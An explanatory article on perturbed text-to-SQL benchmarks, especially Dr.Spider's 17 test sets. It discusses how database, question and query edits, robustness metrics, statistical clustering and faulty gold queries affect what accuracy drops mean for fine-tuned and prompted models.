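# Perturbed text-to-SQL benchmarks: telling overfitting from robustness in fine-tuned language models

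## What do perturbed text-to-SQL benchmarks test, and why was Spider not enough?

Text-to-SQL is the task of translating a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language of relational databases. It lets people who cannot write SQL get answers from a database. Since 2018, researchers have measured much of their progress on one dataset, Spider. On the leaderboard of Yale's *Spider 1.0* site, the best system's queries returned the right result for 53.5% of hidden test questions in May 2020 and 91.2% in November 2023.

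A perturbed benchmark checks how much of such a score remains after a small change. Its makers alter the database, question or target query of existing test examples in a controlled way (a perturbation) and compare a model's accuracy before and after. Accuracy usually falls, but the drop is hard to interpret because several different causes can produce it.

### One question, one query

Take a table called `cars_data`, with four made-up rows:

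| id | cylinders | horsepower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 88 |
| 2 | 8 | 165 |
| 3 | 6 | 110 |
| 4 | 4 | 70 |

A user asks, "What is the number of cars with more than 4 cylinders?" The question comes from Spider itself, where it serves as a specimen of the easy kind. The right query is:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)
FROM cars_data
WHERE cylinders > 4
```

`FROM` picks the table, `WHERE` keeps the rows that meet the condition, and `COUNT(*)` counts them, giving 2. Real databases have several linked tables, and many questions need columns from more than one. The schema is the names, types and links of the tables and columns. A text-to-SQL model takes the question and the schema as input, sometimes with a sample of the database's contents, and outputs a query. The gold query is the reference query that the benchmark counts as correct.

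The two common ways to get a language model to do this are fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning continues a pre-trained model's training on pairs of questions and queries, such as the 7,000 in Spider's training set, and changes the model's weights. In prompting, the user puts the schema, the new question and perhaps a few solved examples into the model's input, and the weights stay the same. Training on thousands of examples from one dataset can teach a model patterns specific to that dataset, so overfitting is mostly a concern for fine-tuned models.

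Spider scores predicted queries with two metrics, and both can misjudge a query. Exact set match splits the predicted query and the gold query into clauses and compares each clause as a set, so the order of columns does not matter. Spider's version ignores values, so `cylinders > 8` would pass in the example above. `COUNT(id)` would fail, although it gives the right answer. Execution accuracy runs both queries and compares the results. It accepts `COUNT(id)`, but it also accepts `WHERE horsepower > 100`, which answers a different question and happens to return 2 on these four rows. To make such false matches rarer, Spider's maintainers switched in November 2020 to running each query on a suite of databases with different contents, according to the changelog of the official code repository, *Spider* (2018). Most papers still call the result execution accuracy.

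Execution accuracy and exact set match can differ widely. On the Spider leaderboard, DIN-SQL, a 2023 system that prompts GPT-4, scores 85.3% on execution and 60% on exact set match. PICARD, a fine-tuned system from 2021, scores 75.1% and 71.9%. Spider's annotators had instructions to use the same query pattern whenever several would work. The gap is probably smaller for PICARD because a model fine-tuned on their queries learns that pattern, while GPT-4's correct queries more often take another form.

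### New databases, familiar questions

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) designed *Spider* to prevent models from doing well by memorising queries. Older datasets such as GeoQuery (American geography) and ATIS (flights) each had a single database and only a few hundred distinct queries, with several paraphrased questions for each query. The same query appeared in both training and test data, so a model could do well by recalling which template went with which phrasing. For Spider, eleven students spent about 1,000 hours writing 10,181 questions and 5,693 distinct queries over 200 databases in 138 domains, from colleges to television shows. Six databases from older datasets brought the total to 206, with 146 used for training, 20 for development and 40 for a hidden test set. No database appears in more than one set.

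Splitting the examples by database made the task much harder. TypeSQL, one of the systems Yu and colleagues tested, got 33.0% of test queries right by exact match when they split the examples at random, so that questions about the same database could appear in both the training and test sets. It got 8.2% when they split by database, and the best system on that split got 12.4%.

So the databases in the development set are new to the model, but the questions are new only in a much weaker sense. The same small group of students, all proficient in SQL, wrote the questions for every split, and their annotation tool showed them the schema and contents of each table as they wrote. The team changed abbreviated column names back into ordinary words, so that "stu_id" became "student id". It ruled out vague questions and questions that need knowledge from outside the database, and it required each question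 to spell out what to return. The team had sensible reasons for these choices, mostly to keep the task feasible and the gold query unambiguous. Together, the choices produced questions that follow the schema closely, and equally so in the training, development and test data.

*Dr.Spider* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes Spider scores as in-distribution results, meaning that the test data was collected by the same process as the training data, even where the databases differ. Ordinary users phrase questions differently. *Improving Generalization in Semantic Parsing by Increasing Natural Language Variation* (2024) contrasts a user who knows SQL and the database, and so names its entities and asks outright for a sum or a filter, with a user who has the same intent but mentions none of these.

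The usual check for overfitting is to compare accuracy on training examples with accuracy on held-out ones. This comparison cannot detect a model's reliance on patterns that appear in both sets.

### The answer is in the wording

In the question about cars, "cylinders" is the name of the column the query needs, and "cars" is most of the table's name. A model could find the column and the table by matching strings, with little understanding of what either word means.

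*Exploring Unexplored Generalization Challenges for Cross-Database Semantic Parsing* (Suhr, Chang and colleagues, 2020) diagnosed the problem early by searching each question for the names of the columns that the gold query compares with a value. Every such column was named in at least 72.4% of Spider's development questions, compared with 0% to 32.4% of questions in eight older datasets.

The 72.4% is misleadingly high. Deng, Awadallah and colleagues (2020), in *Structure-Grounded Pretraining for Text-to-SQL*, repeated the count without the questions whose query compares no column with anything, and got 39.2%. This is consistent with Suhr and colleagues' own estimate that about 55% of Spider examples need no value from the question. If all of those had counted as passes, along with 39.2% of the rest, the total would be within a point of 72.4%. But the stricter count also lowers the figures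 for the older datasets, to 11.4% at most, so Spider's is still much higher.

Many systems of the time were designed to exploit the overlap. They matched strings in the question against the schema and gave the model the matches as hints. This is a crude form of schema linking, which matches words in the question to the tables, columns and values they refer to.

Suhr and colleagues also tested a model without the overlap. They trained it on Spider and on WikiSQL, a larger set of simple single-table questions, and ran it on the eight older datasets with no further training. Execution accuracy was 69.0% on Spider's development set, but on the older datasets it ranged from 41.6% (GeoQuery) to 0.5% (Scholar, a database of academic papers), even after they had filtered out many examples that looked impossible. In a sample of the errors, 40% involved comparing a value with the wrong column, as when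 the model searched for "James Bond" among the names of directors instead of the titles of films.

### Changing one thing at a time

Testing a model on another dataset changes the phrasing, schema and query style all at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused a low score. Three variants of Spider are each meant to isolate a single difference. All three start from Spider's development set because its test set is not public.

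Spider-Realistic, by Deng and colleagues, removes or paraphrases the column names in 508 questions, except for the columns that the query returns, and leaves the gold queries unchanged. *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced Spider-Syn, which replaces schema words in the questions with hand-picked synonyms, such as "nation" for "country". *Exploring Underexplored Limitations of Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Generalization* (Gan, Chen and Purver, 2021) introduced Spider-DK, which has 535 questions, 265 of which were changed so that answering them requires some domain knowledge, such as knowing that "abandoned dogs" are the rows where `abandoned_y` is 1.

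Spider-Syn also shows how common the overlap is. Its annotators found schema words to replace in 5,634 of the 8,034 training and development questions (70%), even though they deliberately left "id", "age", "name" and "year" unchanged.

All three groups tested RAT-SQL, a leading system in 2020, using the early pre-trained language model BERT as its encoder. Its exact set match scores were as follows:

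| Variant | Questions | Before | After | "Before" comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-Realistic | 508 | 69.8% | 58.1% | the whole development set |
| Spider-Syn | 1,034 | 69.7% | 48.2% | the same questions, original wording |
| Spider-DK | 535 | 73.3% | 40.9% | the 535 corresponding originals |

The last column matters because Deng and colleagues picked a complex subset of the development set before they changed anything, so some of the 11.7 points probably reflects that selection. The other two comparisons are properly paired. Dr.Spider later extended the paired design to 17 test sets that together alter databases, questions and queries. This lets researchers measure how many of a model's correct answers remain correct after each change (its relative robustness accuracy).

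Another remedy is to build a new benchmark from more realistic data. *KaggleDBQA* (Lee, Polozov and Richardson, 2021) collected real databases from the web and kept their original formatting. This is closer to practice, but without pairs of original and perturbed examples, we can't attribute a model's wrong answer to one particular change.

### Four reasons for a lower score

Suppose a model scores 70% on the original benchmark and 48% on the perturbed version. The 22-point drop could come from overfitting to patterns in the dataset, memorised examples, a harder task or faulty test items.

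Overfitting here means learning regularities of one dataset that raise the score on it but fail elsewhere. If reliance on shared words caused the drop on Spider-Syn, models should choose the wrong columns more often but still get the general shape of the query right. Gan and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they scored RAT-SQL clause by clause. On a scale from 0 to 1, its score for the `SELECT` clause, which lists the columns to return, fell from 0.910 to 0.699, while its score for choosing the right SQL keywords fell only from 0.897 to 0.876.

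Spider-DK has a clearer example. In Spider's training data, the phrase "from old to young" appears more often with a column for age, where it calls for descending order. With a column for date of birth it calls for ascending order, but a strong model of the time still sorted the dates in descending order. Both columns and the phrase occur in the training set, so missing knowledge is a poor explanation for the error. Lent, Yavuz and colleagues (2021) found a similar problem in *Testing Cross-Database Semantic Parsers Using Canonical Utterances*, using deliberately simple questions generated from templates. When one question asked for a column of total credits, three of four leading models wrapped the column in `SUM`, apparently because of the word "total". All four scored 0% on questions that asked for five or six columns, which people would find easy. Lent and colleagues warn that any one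 of their low scores could have several causes, which their tests cannot separate.

Memorisation is a narrower charge, that the model reproduces particular answers it saw in training. Spider's development set gives a model almost no chance to do this with answers from the training set. Ashsinha1's *Integrity audit*, an undated check with public code on the dataset site Hugging Face, found that 6 of the 1,034 development questions repeat a training question word for word. Only 2 of those also share the gold query, and both are trivial counts. A copied query would usually name the wrong tables anyway, because the two sets use different databases. The audit does not cover contamination from pre-training. The development set, including its gold queries, has been on the public web for years, so a large language model may have seen it then.

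A change can also make the task harder for anyone, trained on Spider or not. Gan and colleagues asked five computer science graduate students to write a query for the GeoQuery question "how many major cities are there?" None wrote the right one, because "major" in GeoQuery means a population above 150,000, which the question doesn't state. In Scholar, a request for papers should by convention return their ID numbers, not their titles. A model's failure on such items is very weak evidence of overfitting. Suhr and colleagues acknowledge that some of the collapse they measured is of this kind. They judged the choice of which column to return ambiguous in 26.9% of the errors they examined.

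Some of Spider's test items are also faulty. Pourreza and Rafiei (2023), in *Evaluating Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Models and Benchmarks*, checked by hand the development questions that two top systems had failed according to the benchmark. Of the queries marked wrong, 25% of the fine-tuned system's and 87% of those from the system that prompted GPT-4 were correct. A third of the gold queries for these questions were wrong. In one typical dispute, over a question about car makers, the model returned "Ford Motor Company" and the gold query returned "Ford". In addition, 22.6% of the gold queries in the development set can return different rows depending on how the database breaks a tie, as when two students are equally young and the query keeps only one.

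A wrong gold query lowers a model's score both before and after the change, so in a paired test it adds more noise than bias. Errors introduced by the change are worse because they lower only the "after" score. In one Spider-Syn question, "dog pets" became "puppy pets", but the gold query still looks for dogs of any age. Gan and colleagues defend the item because the database has no separate entry for puppies, and they promise only that the gold query still fits, not that the meaning is identical. A careful reader could reasonably accept a model's failure to produce that query. But Gan and colleagues replaced words for values like this one in only 27 questions, far too few to explain a 21-point drop.

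## How are Dr.Spider's 17 test sets made?

Chang and colleagues built Dr.Spider by editing Spider's development set in 17 ways: 3 edits to the database, 9 to the question and 5 to the query. Each kind of edit has its own test set, which pairs every changed example with its original. Together the sets hold 15,269 pairs: 5,854 with a changed database, 7,593 with a changed question and 1,822 with a changed query. The development set has 1,034 questions, so each has nearly 15 changed versions on average. Researchers still use all 17 sets, most recently in *VCoT-SQL* (2026), which tests a system that writes a query and then validates it.

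The earlier question about cars can show the three kinds of edit side by side. The edited versions are illustrations that follow Dr.Spider's rules, and the results come from the same four made-up rows.

| Edit | Question | Condition in the gold query | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | What is the number of cars with more than 4 cylinders? | `cylinders > 4` | 2 |
| Database | (same) | `cyl > 4` | 2 |
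| Question | How many cars have more than 4 cylinders? | `cylinders > 4` | 2 |
| Query | What is the number of cars with at least 4 cylinders? | `cylinders >= 4` | 4 |

The database and question edits preserve the question's meaning and test whether the model still writes a correct SQL query. The query edit changes the meaning while leaving almost every word of the question in place, so the model has to change its SQL to match.

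A model could pass one of these tests because of a flaw that might make it fail the other. If it ignored small differences in wording, it would handle "How many cars have" well but would also treat "at least 4" as "more than 4". A model that reacted to every word would distinguish those two phrases but might fail on "How many". According to Chang and colleagues, earlier robustness sets for text-to-SQL contained only meaning-preserving edits, so they could not expose a model that was too insensitive.

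### Renaming and replacing columns

Two of the three database sets only rename columns, leaving the question unchanged. Schema-synonym turns `country` into `nation`, for example, and Schema-abbreviation turns `ranking-points` into `rank-pts`. Spider-Syn made the same kind of swap in the question instead. The effect is similar, because a model can no longer find the column by matching strings. The abbreviations also bring back a difficulty that Spider had removed by turning names like "stu_id" into "student id".

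The synonyms come from a dictionary that Pi, Wang and colleagues (2022) made for *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models Against Natural and Realistic Adversarial Table Perturbation*, and the abbreviations come from a public website of acronyms. In their own benchmark, Pi and colleagues replaced every column they could, which on Spider was an average of 2.62 of the 5.45 columns in a table, with 3.33 candidate names for each. For Dr.Spider, Chang and colleagues instead sampled a subset of the possible replacements for each database, repeated the sampling five times and removed duplicates. A program then renamed the columns in the database and in the gold queries that use them.

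Chang and colleagues kept an example only if its query mentions a renamed column, because of a result in *MT-Teql* (Ma and Wang, 2022). Ma and Wang tested nine systems with schema changes that leave the correct query the same, such as renaming a column it doesn't use. Renaming of that kind changed the systems' output for only 1.2% of inputs on average. Ma and Wang used the gold queries only to find unused columns, since they checked whether a system's output stayed the same, not whether it was correct. Chang and colleagues had to rewrite the gold query for each example, but they test the cases where renaming is more likely to cause errors. Their database scores are therefore a poor estimate of the effect of renaming a few columns in a working database, where many questions wouldn't involve those columns.

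The third database set, DBcontent-equivalence, replaces a column and its contents with one or more columns that hold equivalent information. Experts first listed the possible substitutions for each column:

- A text column can split into several, as when `name` becomes `first_name` and `last_name`.
- A column with a few fixed values can become one or more yes/no columns, or the reverse, as when `pettype` becomes `is_dog` and `is_cat`.
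- A number can become a related number, as when `age` becomes `birthyear`.

The question stays the same in each case, but the gold query may need a different form. Suppose that a user asks for the songs of the youngest singer. With ages in the table, the query ends like this:

```sql
ORDER BY age LIMIT 1
```

With birth years, it has to end like this:

```sql
ORDER BY birthyear DESC LIMIT 1
```

The youngest singer has the lowest age but the latest birth year, so replacing age with birth year flips the sort order, as it did for dates of birth in Spider-DK. In a question about dogs, the condition `pettype = 'dog'` becomes `is_dog = True`, so a word that used to match a value in the table now matches part of a column name. Chang and colleagues think that handling such changes takes additional common-sense reasoning, so a lower score on this set may partly reflect a harder task.

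Dr.Spider leaves out queries whose new version would need SQL grammar that the models had not seen. The finished set has 382 pairs, compared with 2,619 in the synonym set and 2,853 in the abbreviation set.

### Nine ways to reword a question

A synonym dictionary can replace "hometown" with "birthplace", but it can't turn "teachers whose hometown is" into "teachers who were born in". To find out how people reword questions, Chang and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to write five paraphrases of each of 100 Spider questions.

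The workers got a short description of the database's topic and its main tables and columns, but did not see the schema or the contents. The description left out the obvious ones (such as names and grades in a table of students) because mentioning them tended to make people follow the structure of the schema. Spider's own annotators, by contrast, could see the tables.

Only 270 of the 500 paraphrases kept the original meaning, which is easy to lose because a slight shift that wouldn't matter in conversation can point to a different column. The workers' instructions warned of one such case, where the original asks for an airline's abbreviation and the paraphrase asks for its "details".

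Chang and colleagues then compared the 270 good paraphrases with their originals, looking at words that signal an SQL keyword (such as "number of" for `COUNT`), name a column or give a value. Eight of their nine categories depend on which of these words changed and how. The ninth, Others, is for paraphrases that change none of them. The examples below are from the finished benchmark, and some are shortened.

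| Category | Pairs | Original | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword-synonym | 953 | "the greatest number of players" | "the largest player population" |
| Keyword-carrier | 399 | "Count the number of dogs that went through a treatment." | "How many dogs have been treated?" |
| Column-synonym | 563 | "each type of pet" | "each category of pets" |
| Column-carrier | 579 | "Find the name of tourney that has more than 10 matches." | "Which tournament has more than 10 games?" |
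| Column-attribute | 119 | "the car model with the highest mpg" | "the car model that is most gas efficient" |
| Column-value | 304 | "the first name Timmothy and the last name Ward" | "Timmothy Ward" |
| Value-synonym | 506 | "not 'USA'" | "not US" |
| Multitype | 1,351 | "names of countries with the top 3 largest population" | "Which three countries have the highest population?" |
| Others | 2,819 | "What is the average, minimum, and maximum age" | "Show me your data on the average, minimum, and maximum ages" |

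A carrier is the phrase that frames the question. "How many" implies a count without the word "number", and "Which tournament" implies that the user wants a name. In Column-attribute, a description such as "most gas efficient" replaces the name of the miles-per-gallon column. In Column-value, the model must infer the column from the value alone. In Value-synonym, the column is still easy to find, but the database stores "USA", so a query that searches for "US" won't match it.

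A question can contain changes other than the one its category describes. The Column-carrier example drops the word "name", as it should, but it also changes "tourney" to "tournament" and "matches" to "games". If a model failed on it, the missing word might not be the reason.

*SQLSpace* (2025) argues that benchmarks with hand-designed categories can miss weaknesses that fall outside those categories or appear only when certain properties combine. Chang and colleagues did base their categories on paraphrases that people wrote, though from a sample of only 100 questions. The objection about combinations is stronger, because Multitype puts all combinations into one set.

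The Others set serves as a control. A model might fail on any paraphrase simply because the wording is unfamiliar. If accuracy falls as far on Others as on Column-synonym, general rewording is enough to explain the drop. If it falls much further on Column-synonym, the changed column word is the more likely cause. The control is imperfect because the two sets draw on different original questions, and the Others paraphrases may also be milder. For example, "Show me your data on" is a small change compared with "most gas efficient".

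### Generating and checking the paraphrases

Chang and colleagues used OPT-66B, an open language model with 66 billion parameters, to write the benchmark's paraphrases because scaling up the crowd work and sorting its results by hand would have been expensive. Each category had its own prompt, with an instruction, five solved examples from the crowd workers, the new question, and the keywords, columns or values whose wording had to change.

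For Column-value, the instruction was to mention the type of a thing only implicitly. One of the solved examples gives the fact that a cat is a type of pet, then shortens "students who do not own cats as pets" to "students who don't own cats", and ends with a brief explanation that the paraphrase removes "as pets". OPT had to write such an explanation too, an idea Chang and colleagues took from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning.

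OPT produced 20 paraphrases per question, five at each of four randomness settings. Higher settings make the paraphrases more varied, but more of them change the question's meaning. This took about five days on eight GPUs.

Three automatic filters came next:

1. A program removed duplicates.
2. A second language model, BART-large, removed paraphrases that seemed to change the meaning. It had learned from general English sentence pairs to judge whether one sentence follows from another.
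3. A set of rules removed paraphrases that did not fit their category. For columns and values, the rules relied on existing annotations of which words in a Spider question refer to what. For SQL keywords, they used lists of common phrases, such as "more than", "above" and "older than" for `>`. Outside Others, a paraphrase that kept all the original signals was out.

The filtering rules were deliberately lenient, and they kept at most five paraphrases per question in each category. Three annotators who knew SQL then reviewed the remaining paraphrases alongside the gold queries. They accepted 63% as having the right meaning and category. If no more were removed later, the annotators must have read about 12,000 paraphrases to arrive at 7,593. For example, they rejected "Which songs have titles and singers?" as a paraphrase of a request for song titles and singer names.

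Chang and colleagues compare the 63% with the 54% of crowd paraphrases that kept the meaning, and take it as a sign that their method works. But the machine's paraphrases had already passed the automatic filters and the crowd's had not, so the comparison doesn't show that OPT is better than people at preserving meaning. The 63% also means that the filters alone would have left many bad items in the benchmark. Newer tools have a similar problem. In an evaluation of *perturber* (2026), a service that generates altered versions of a text, a judge found that the meaning stayed the same in every text with changed formatting, but in only 74% of those with word-level changes.

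Human review has limits too. All three annotators reviewed 5% of the paraphrases, and their Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.61. That is respectable but still allows for considerable disagreement. For the other paraphrases, a single annotator could decide, so some borderline ones are probably in the benchmark only because of who reviewed them.

Crowd workers found the machine-generated paraphrases about as clear and fluent as Spider's original questions. They rated samples of both on a scale from 1 to 3. The originals averaged 2.7 for both clarity and fluency, and the paraphrases averaged 2.6 for clarity and 2.7 for fluency. However, the raters saw each question with its database but not alongside its counterpart, so the scores don't measure whether a paraphrase matches its original.

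Errors in Spider also carry over to Dr.Spider, and one bad gold query can end up in many pairs. *GBV-SQL* (2025) counted 245 annotation errors in Spider's development set. One affects a question that Chang and colleagues use to illustrate Value-synonym, which asks for airlines with "at least 10 flights". The gold query returns only those with more than 10, as *N-Best Hypotheses Reranking for Text-To-SQL Systems* (2022) points out. The crowd paraphrase printed beside the question is also wrong, because it asks how many airlines there are instead of which ones.

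### Small edits that change the answer

For the five query sets, a program changes one element of the gold query and the matching words in the question. It makes at most five versions of each example.

| Set | Pairs | Question before and after | Query before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 178 | "more than one" → "at least one" | `> 1` → `>= 1` |
| Sort-order | 192 | "from the oldest to the youngest" → "from the youngest to the oldest" | `DESC` → `ASC` |
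| NonDB-number | 131 | "3 youngest winners" → "5 youngest winners" | `LIMIT 3` → `LIMIT 5` |
| DB-text | 911 | "singers from France" → "singers from Netherlands" | `'France'` → `'Netherlands'` |
| DB-number | 410 | "horsepower more than 150" → "horsepower more than 145" | `> 150` → `> 145` |

One of the two number sets changes values that the database could contain, such as a horsepower of 150. The other changes how many rows the query returns, such as the 3 in "3 youngest winners", which is not in any table. In both sets the new number is within 10 of the old one.

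Most of the other rules keep the new wording familiar, so that a failure can be attributed to the changed meaning rather than an odd phrase. When `>` becomes `>=`, the program writes "at least", which is common in Spider's training questions, rather than "no less than", which would belong in Keyword-synonym. It changes "older than" to "younger than" rather than "lighter than", though both can signal `<`. Numbers keep their format, so "3rd" becomes "4th" and "three" becomes "four". The program skips 0 and 1, which questions often express without a number. It changes a text value only if the question spells it exactly as the database does, because Value-synonym covers different spellings.

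(The lists of phrases printed in the paper have "at most" under `>=` and "at least" under `<=`, which is the wrong way round. The worked examples are correct, so this may be just a misprint.)

The idea behind these sets is older than Dr.Spider. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that dataset makers slightly edit their own test examples so that the right answer changes. In a task where a model judges whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs, "two" dogs might become "three". Any accidental patterns that helped a model with the original remain in the edited version, but they now lead to the wrong answer. Gardner and colleagues call this almost the opposite of an adversarial example, which changes the input so that the model's answer changes but the right answer does not.

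Gardner and colleagues wanted experts to write these edits by hand. A program that changes the right answer usually has to work out the new one, which requires it to be able to do the task already. Text-to-SQL is an exception because the gold query is itself a program. After a rule replaces `>` with `>=`, running the query on the database gives the new answer. This made the query sets easy to produce but limited them to edits that a simple rule can make. None of the five query sets changes which column is requested or adds another table.

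Gardner and colleagues also warn that tests like these have only negative predictive power, meaning they can reveal a model's errors but can't confirm language understanding. In DB-text, for example, a model that got the question about French singers right can often get the Dutch version right by replacing "France" with "Netherlands" in the same query.

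## What does a fall in accuracy measure?

Each pair in Dr.Spider has one of four outcomes, because a model can be right or wrong on both the original and the edited version. Chang and colleagues calculate all the robustness figures they report by counting these outcomes.

| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | *a* (kept) | *b* (lost) |
| **Wrong before** | *c* (gained) | *d* (wrong twice) |

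The table below shows how each metric is calculated, where *n* is the total number of pairs. The last column applies the metrics to RAT-SQL on DB-text, the set in which, for example, a question about singers from France becomes one about singers from the Netherlands.

| Metric | Formula | RAT-SQL on DB-text |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-perturbation accuracy | (*a* + *b*) / *n* | 524 / 911 = 57.5% |
| Post-perturbation accuracy | (*a* + *c*) / *n* | 466 / 911 = 51.2% |
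| Percentage drop | (*b* − *c*) / (*a* + *b*) | 58 / 524 = 11.1% |
| Relative robustness accuracy | *a* / (*a* + *b*) | 415 / 524 = 79.2% |

The percentage drop subtracts the gained answers from the lost ones. Relative robustness measures only what happened to the answers that were correct before the perturbation, so it excludes gains. The percentage drop is therefore never larger than the share of answers lost, and the two are equal only when the model gains no answers.

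### Lost answers and gained answers

Chang and colleagues publish percentages and the size of each set, so the counts can be calculated. On DB-text, RAT-SQL had 524 correct answers before the change. It kept 415 of them, lost 109 and gained 51 new ones. Its total fell by 11%, although it lost 21% of its original correct answers.

Accuracy can rise while a model loses correct answers. PICARD's total barely changed on the same set, from 589 correct answers to 593, but it lost 35 and gained 39.

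The measured change also depends on whether the metric is execution accuracy or exact set match. RAT-SQL's exact set match on DB-text rose from 63.6% to 65.0%, while its execution accuracy fell. Spider's exact set match ignores values, so the model was mostly still producing the right clauses and columns but putting the wrong text in the condition. Someone who saw only the execution figures might conclude that a new country name had caused the model to get the query's structure wrong.

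PICARD's result on NonDB-number, where "3 youngest winners" becomes "5 youngest winners", is a much smaller case. PICARD got 109 of the set's 131 pairs right before the change and 101 after it. Its relative robustness of 92.7% means that those 101 were all among the original 109, so it lost eight answers and gained none. Chang and colleagues single out this 7.3% drop, which is based on those eight examples, as a surprising weakness in an otherwise stable model.

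Which metric to use depends on the purpose. For the accuracy a user would get on the edited questions, post-perturbation accuracy is enough. Relative robustness is better for asking whether a model's correct answers are stable, and Chang and colleagues prefer it for comparing models because it takes their different starting points into account. It does so only partly, since each model's score covers a different set of questions, the ones that model got right. A weak model's set probably contains more of the easy questions, which may also be easier to keep. (Effective robustness, a separate measure, deals with the starting point in another way.)

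### Eight answers, perhaps two questions

A fall in accuracy on a small test set could be due to chance. The standard check for paired results is McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs whose outcome changed. If the edit made no difference overall, about as many answers should change from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

For RAT-SQL on DB-text, a split of 109 to 51 has a probability below 1 in 100,000 under that assumption. For PICARD on NonDB-number, the chance that all eight changes go the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008. Both drops are significant at the usual threshold of 0.05.

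But the test assumes that the pairs are independent, and those in Dr.Spider are not independent because one original question can produce up to five edited versions. Chang and colleagues' example for this set is a question about the youngest winners in a tennis database. PICARD translates "3 youngest winners" correctly but turns "8 youngest winners" into a condition that the age is 8. Versions of this question with different numbers could account for up to five of the eight losses, and two original questions could account for all eight.

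Counting questions instead of pairs can change whether the result is statistically significant. If the eight losses came from only two questions, the probability would be 0.5, the same as for two coins landing on the same side. The losses would have to come from at least six different questions for the probability to fall below 0.05, and the published table doesn't show how many questions were involved. A plain T5-3B, the kind of fine-tuned model PICARD is based on, kept all 107 of its correct answers on this set, so I would not conclude from PICARD's eight losses that such models are insensitive to numbers.

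The RAT-SQL result is stronger. In the extreme case where each original had five versions that always changed together, the test statistic would fall by a factor of five, from 21 to about 4.2, and the probability would rise to about 0.04.

Clustering is a bigger problem in the database sets. Renaming a column can affect every question that needs it, and Spider's development set has only 20 databases. Chang and colleagues sampled at most five renamings for each, so the 2,853 pairs in Schema-abbreviation come from at most 100 altered databases. To get a better margin of error, one could resample whole databases many times, with all their pairs, and record how much the score varies. Chang and colleagues publish no significance tests or margins of error of either kind.

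### How the average weights the sets

Chang and colleagues report overall Dr.Spider accuracy as a macro-average, the unweighted mean of the accuracies on each set. Column-attribute, with 119 pairs, therefore counts as much as Schema-abbreviation, with 2,853, and each Column-attribute pair has about 24 times the weight of a Schema-abbreviation pair.

For PICARD on all 17 sets this hardly matters. The macro-average falls from 76.6% to 65.9%, a drop of 14.0%, and pooling all the pairs gives a drop of 13.8%. On the three database sets alone, the choice matters a lot:

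| PICARD, database sets | Before | After | Percentage drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the three sets | 78.9% | 55.0% | 30% |
| All 5,854 pairs pooled | 75.0% | 59.7% | 20% |

The first and second rows differ because DBcontent-equivalence, the hardest set for PICARD, has a third of the weight in the first and about 7% in the second.

Weighting can also decide which model comes out ahead. Chang and colleagues compare PICARD with Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained on public code. They prompted Codex with the schema and a few sample rows instead of fine-tuning it on Spider. PICARD has the higher relative robustness on the macro-average, 83.0% to 81.9%, but Codex is ahead when the pairs are pooled, 84.0% to 83.2%. Gaps this small would be doubtful even without the clustering, and anyone who claims that either model is more robust overall needs to specify which average they are using.

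Pooling the sets isn't correct either, because it weights each set by its size. That size depends on things like how many paraphrases survived the filters, which has little to do with how often real users phrase questions that way. An organisation that knew how often its columns get renamed could weight the sets accordingly. Without that knowledge, the scores for individual sets are more informative than any average.

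### Some loss is guaranteed

Relative robustness has another weakness, because it considers only the questions a model answered correctly the first time. Language models often have some randomness in their output, so a model may get a borderline question right on one run and wrong on the next. Some of the selected answers were therefore right by chance, and the model may get those questions wrong the second time even if the perturbation made them no harder.

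Take 100 questions that a model answers as follows:

- It always gets 60 right.
- It always gets 20 wrong.
- It gets each of the other 20 right half the time.

On an average first run it scores 70. If it runs again on exactly the same questions, it scores about 70 again, but it keeps only 65 of its first 70 correct answers, the reliable 60 and half of the 10 lucky ones. Its relative robustness is 93%, which a reader would take as a 7% loss caused by perturbation, even though the questions did not change. The percentage drop avoids this bias because it also counts the roughly five questions that the model gets right only on the second run.

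A fine-tuned model that always picks its output in the same fixed way would repeat itself exactly on an unchanged question. It can still have borderline questions that any small edit would tip one way or the other. T5-3B with an added feature that matches words in the question to database values shows what this might look like. On Column-attribute it went from 59 right to 58, and its relative robustness was 83.1%. It had lost ten answers and gained nine. The 83.1% looks like a weakness in handling implied columns, but such an even exchange is what one would expect if the rewording had merely reshuffled the borderline cases. (Some paraphrases might also have been truly easier and others truly harder. The counts can't separate the two.)

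Some of the 109 answers RAT-SQL lost on DB-text were probably borderline, and the 51 it gained suggest a fair amount of reshuffling. The net loss of 58 is therefore a better estimate of how much harder the edited questions were for the model. The 109 losses are more useful as a measure of how unstable its answers were.

If a model's output is random, running the unedited questions twice gives the relative robustness it would have with no perturbation. This is the baseline for the score on each edited set. For a model with fixed output, a set of harmless rewordings can serve as the baseline instead, and the Others set in Dr.Spider is roughly that. PICARD kept 96.1% of its answers on Others and Codex kept 87.1%, so a 13% loss on another question set would mean much less for Codex than for PICARD.

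### When the gold query is wrong

All of these counts are based on the assumption that the gold queries are correct. Sabadosh and Kotsovsky (2026), in *Text-to-SQL Dataset Quality Assessment*, audited all 11,840 examples in the full release of Spider, using GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges. Both models judged 8–10% of the gold queries incorrect, and they disagreed on another 23–27%. Sabadosh and Kotsovsky then reviewed 367 flagged items by hand and confirmed defects in 263 (72%). Because 99.97% of the queries run without an error, checking only that they execute would have found almost no defects.

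The 8–10% is lower than the rate in *GBV-SQL*, which counts 245 errors in the 1,034 development questions, or about 24%. The count depends a good deal on whether the auditor includes ambiguous questions and slightly wrong queries.

Faults already in Spider have a limited effect on a paired test. Suppose 10% of the gold queries are so wrong that no correct answer can match them, and a model's true accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. If the faults are spread evenly, its measured accuracy falls from 72% to 54%. Both scores are too low, and the drop is 18 points instead of 20, but the percentage drop is still 25% and relative robustness is also unchanged.

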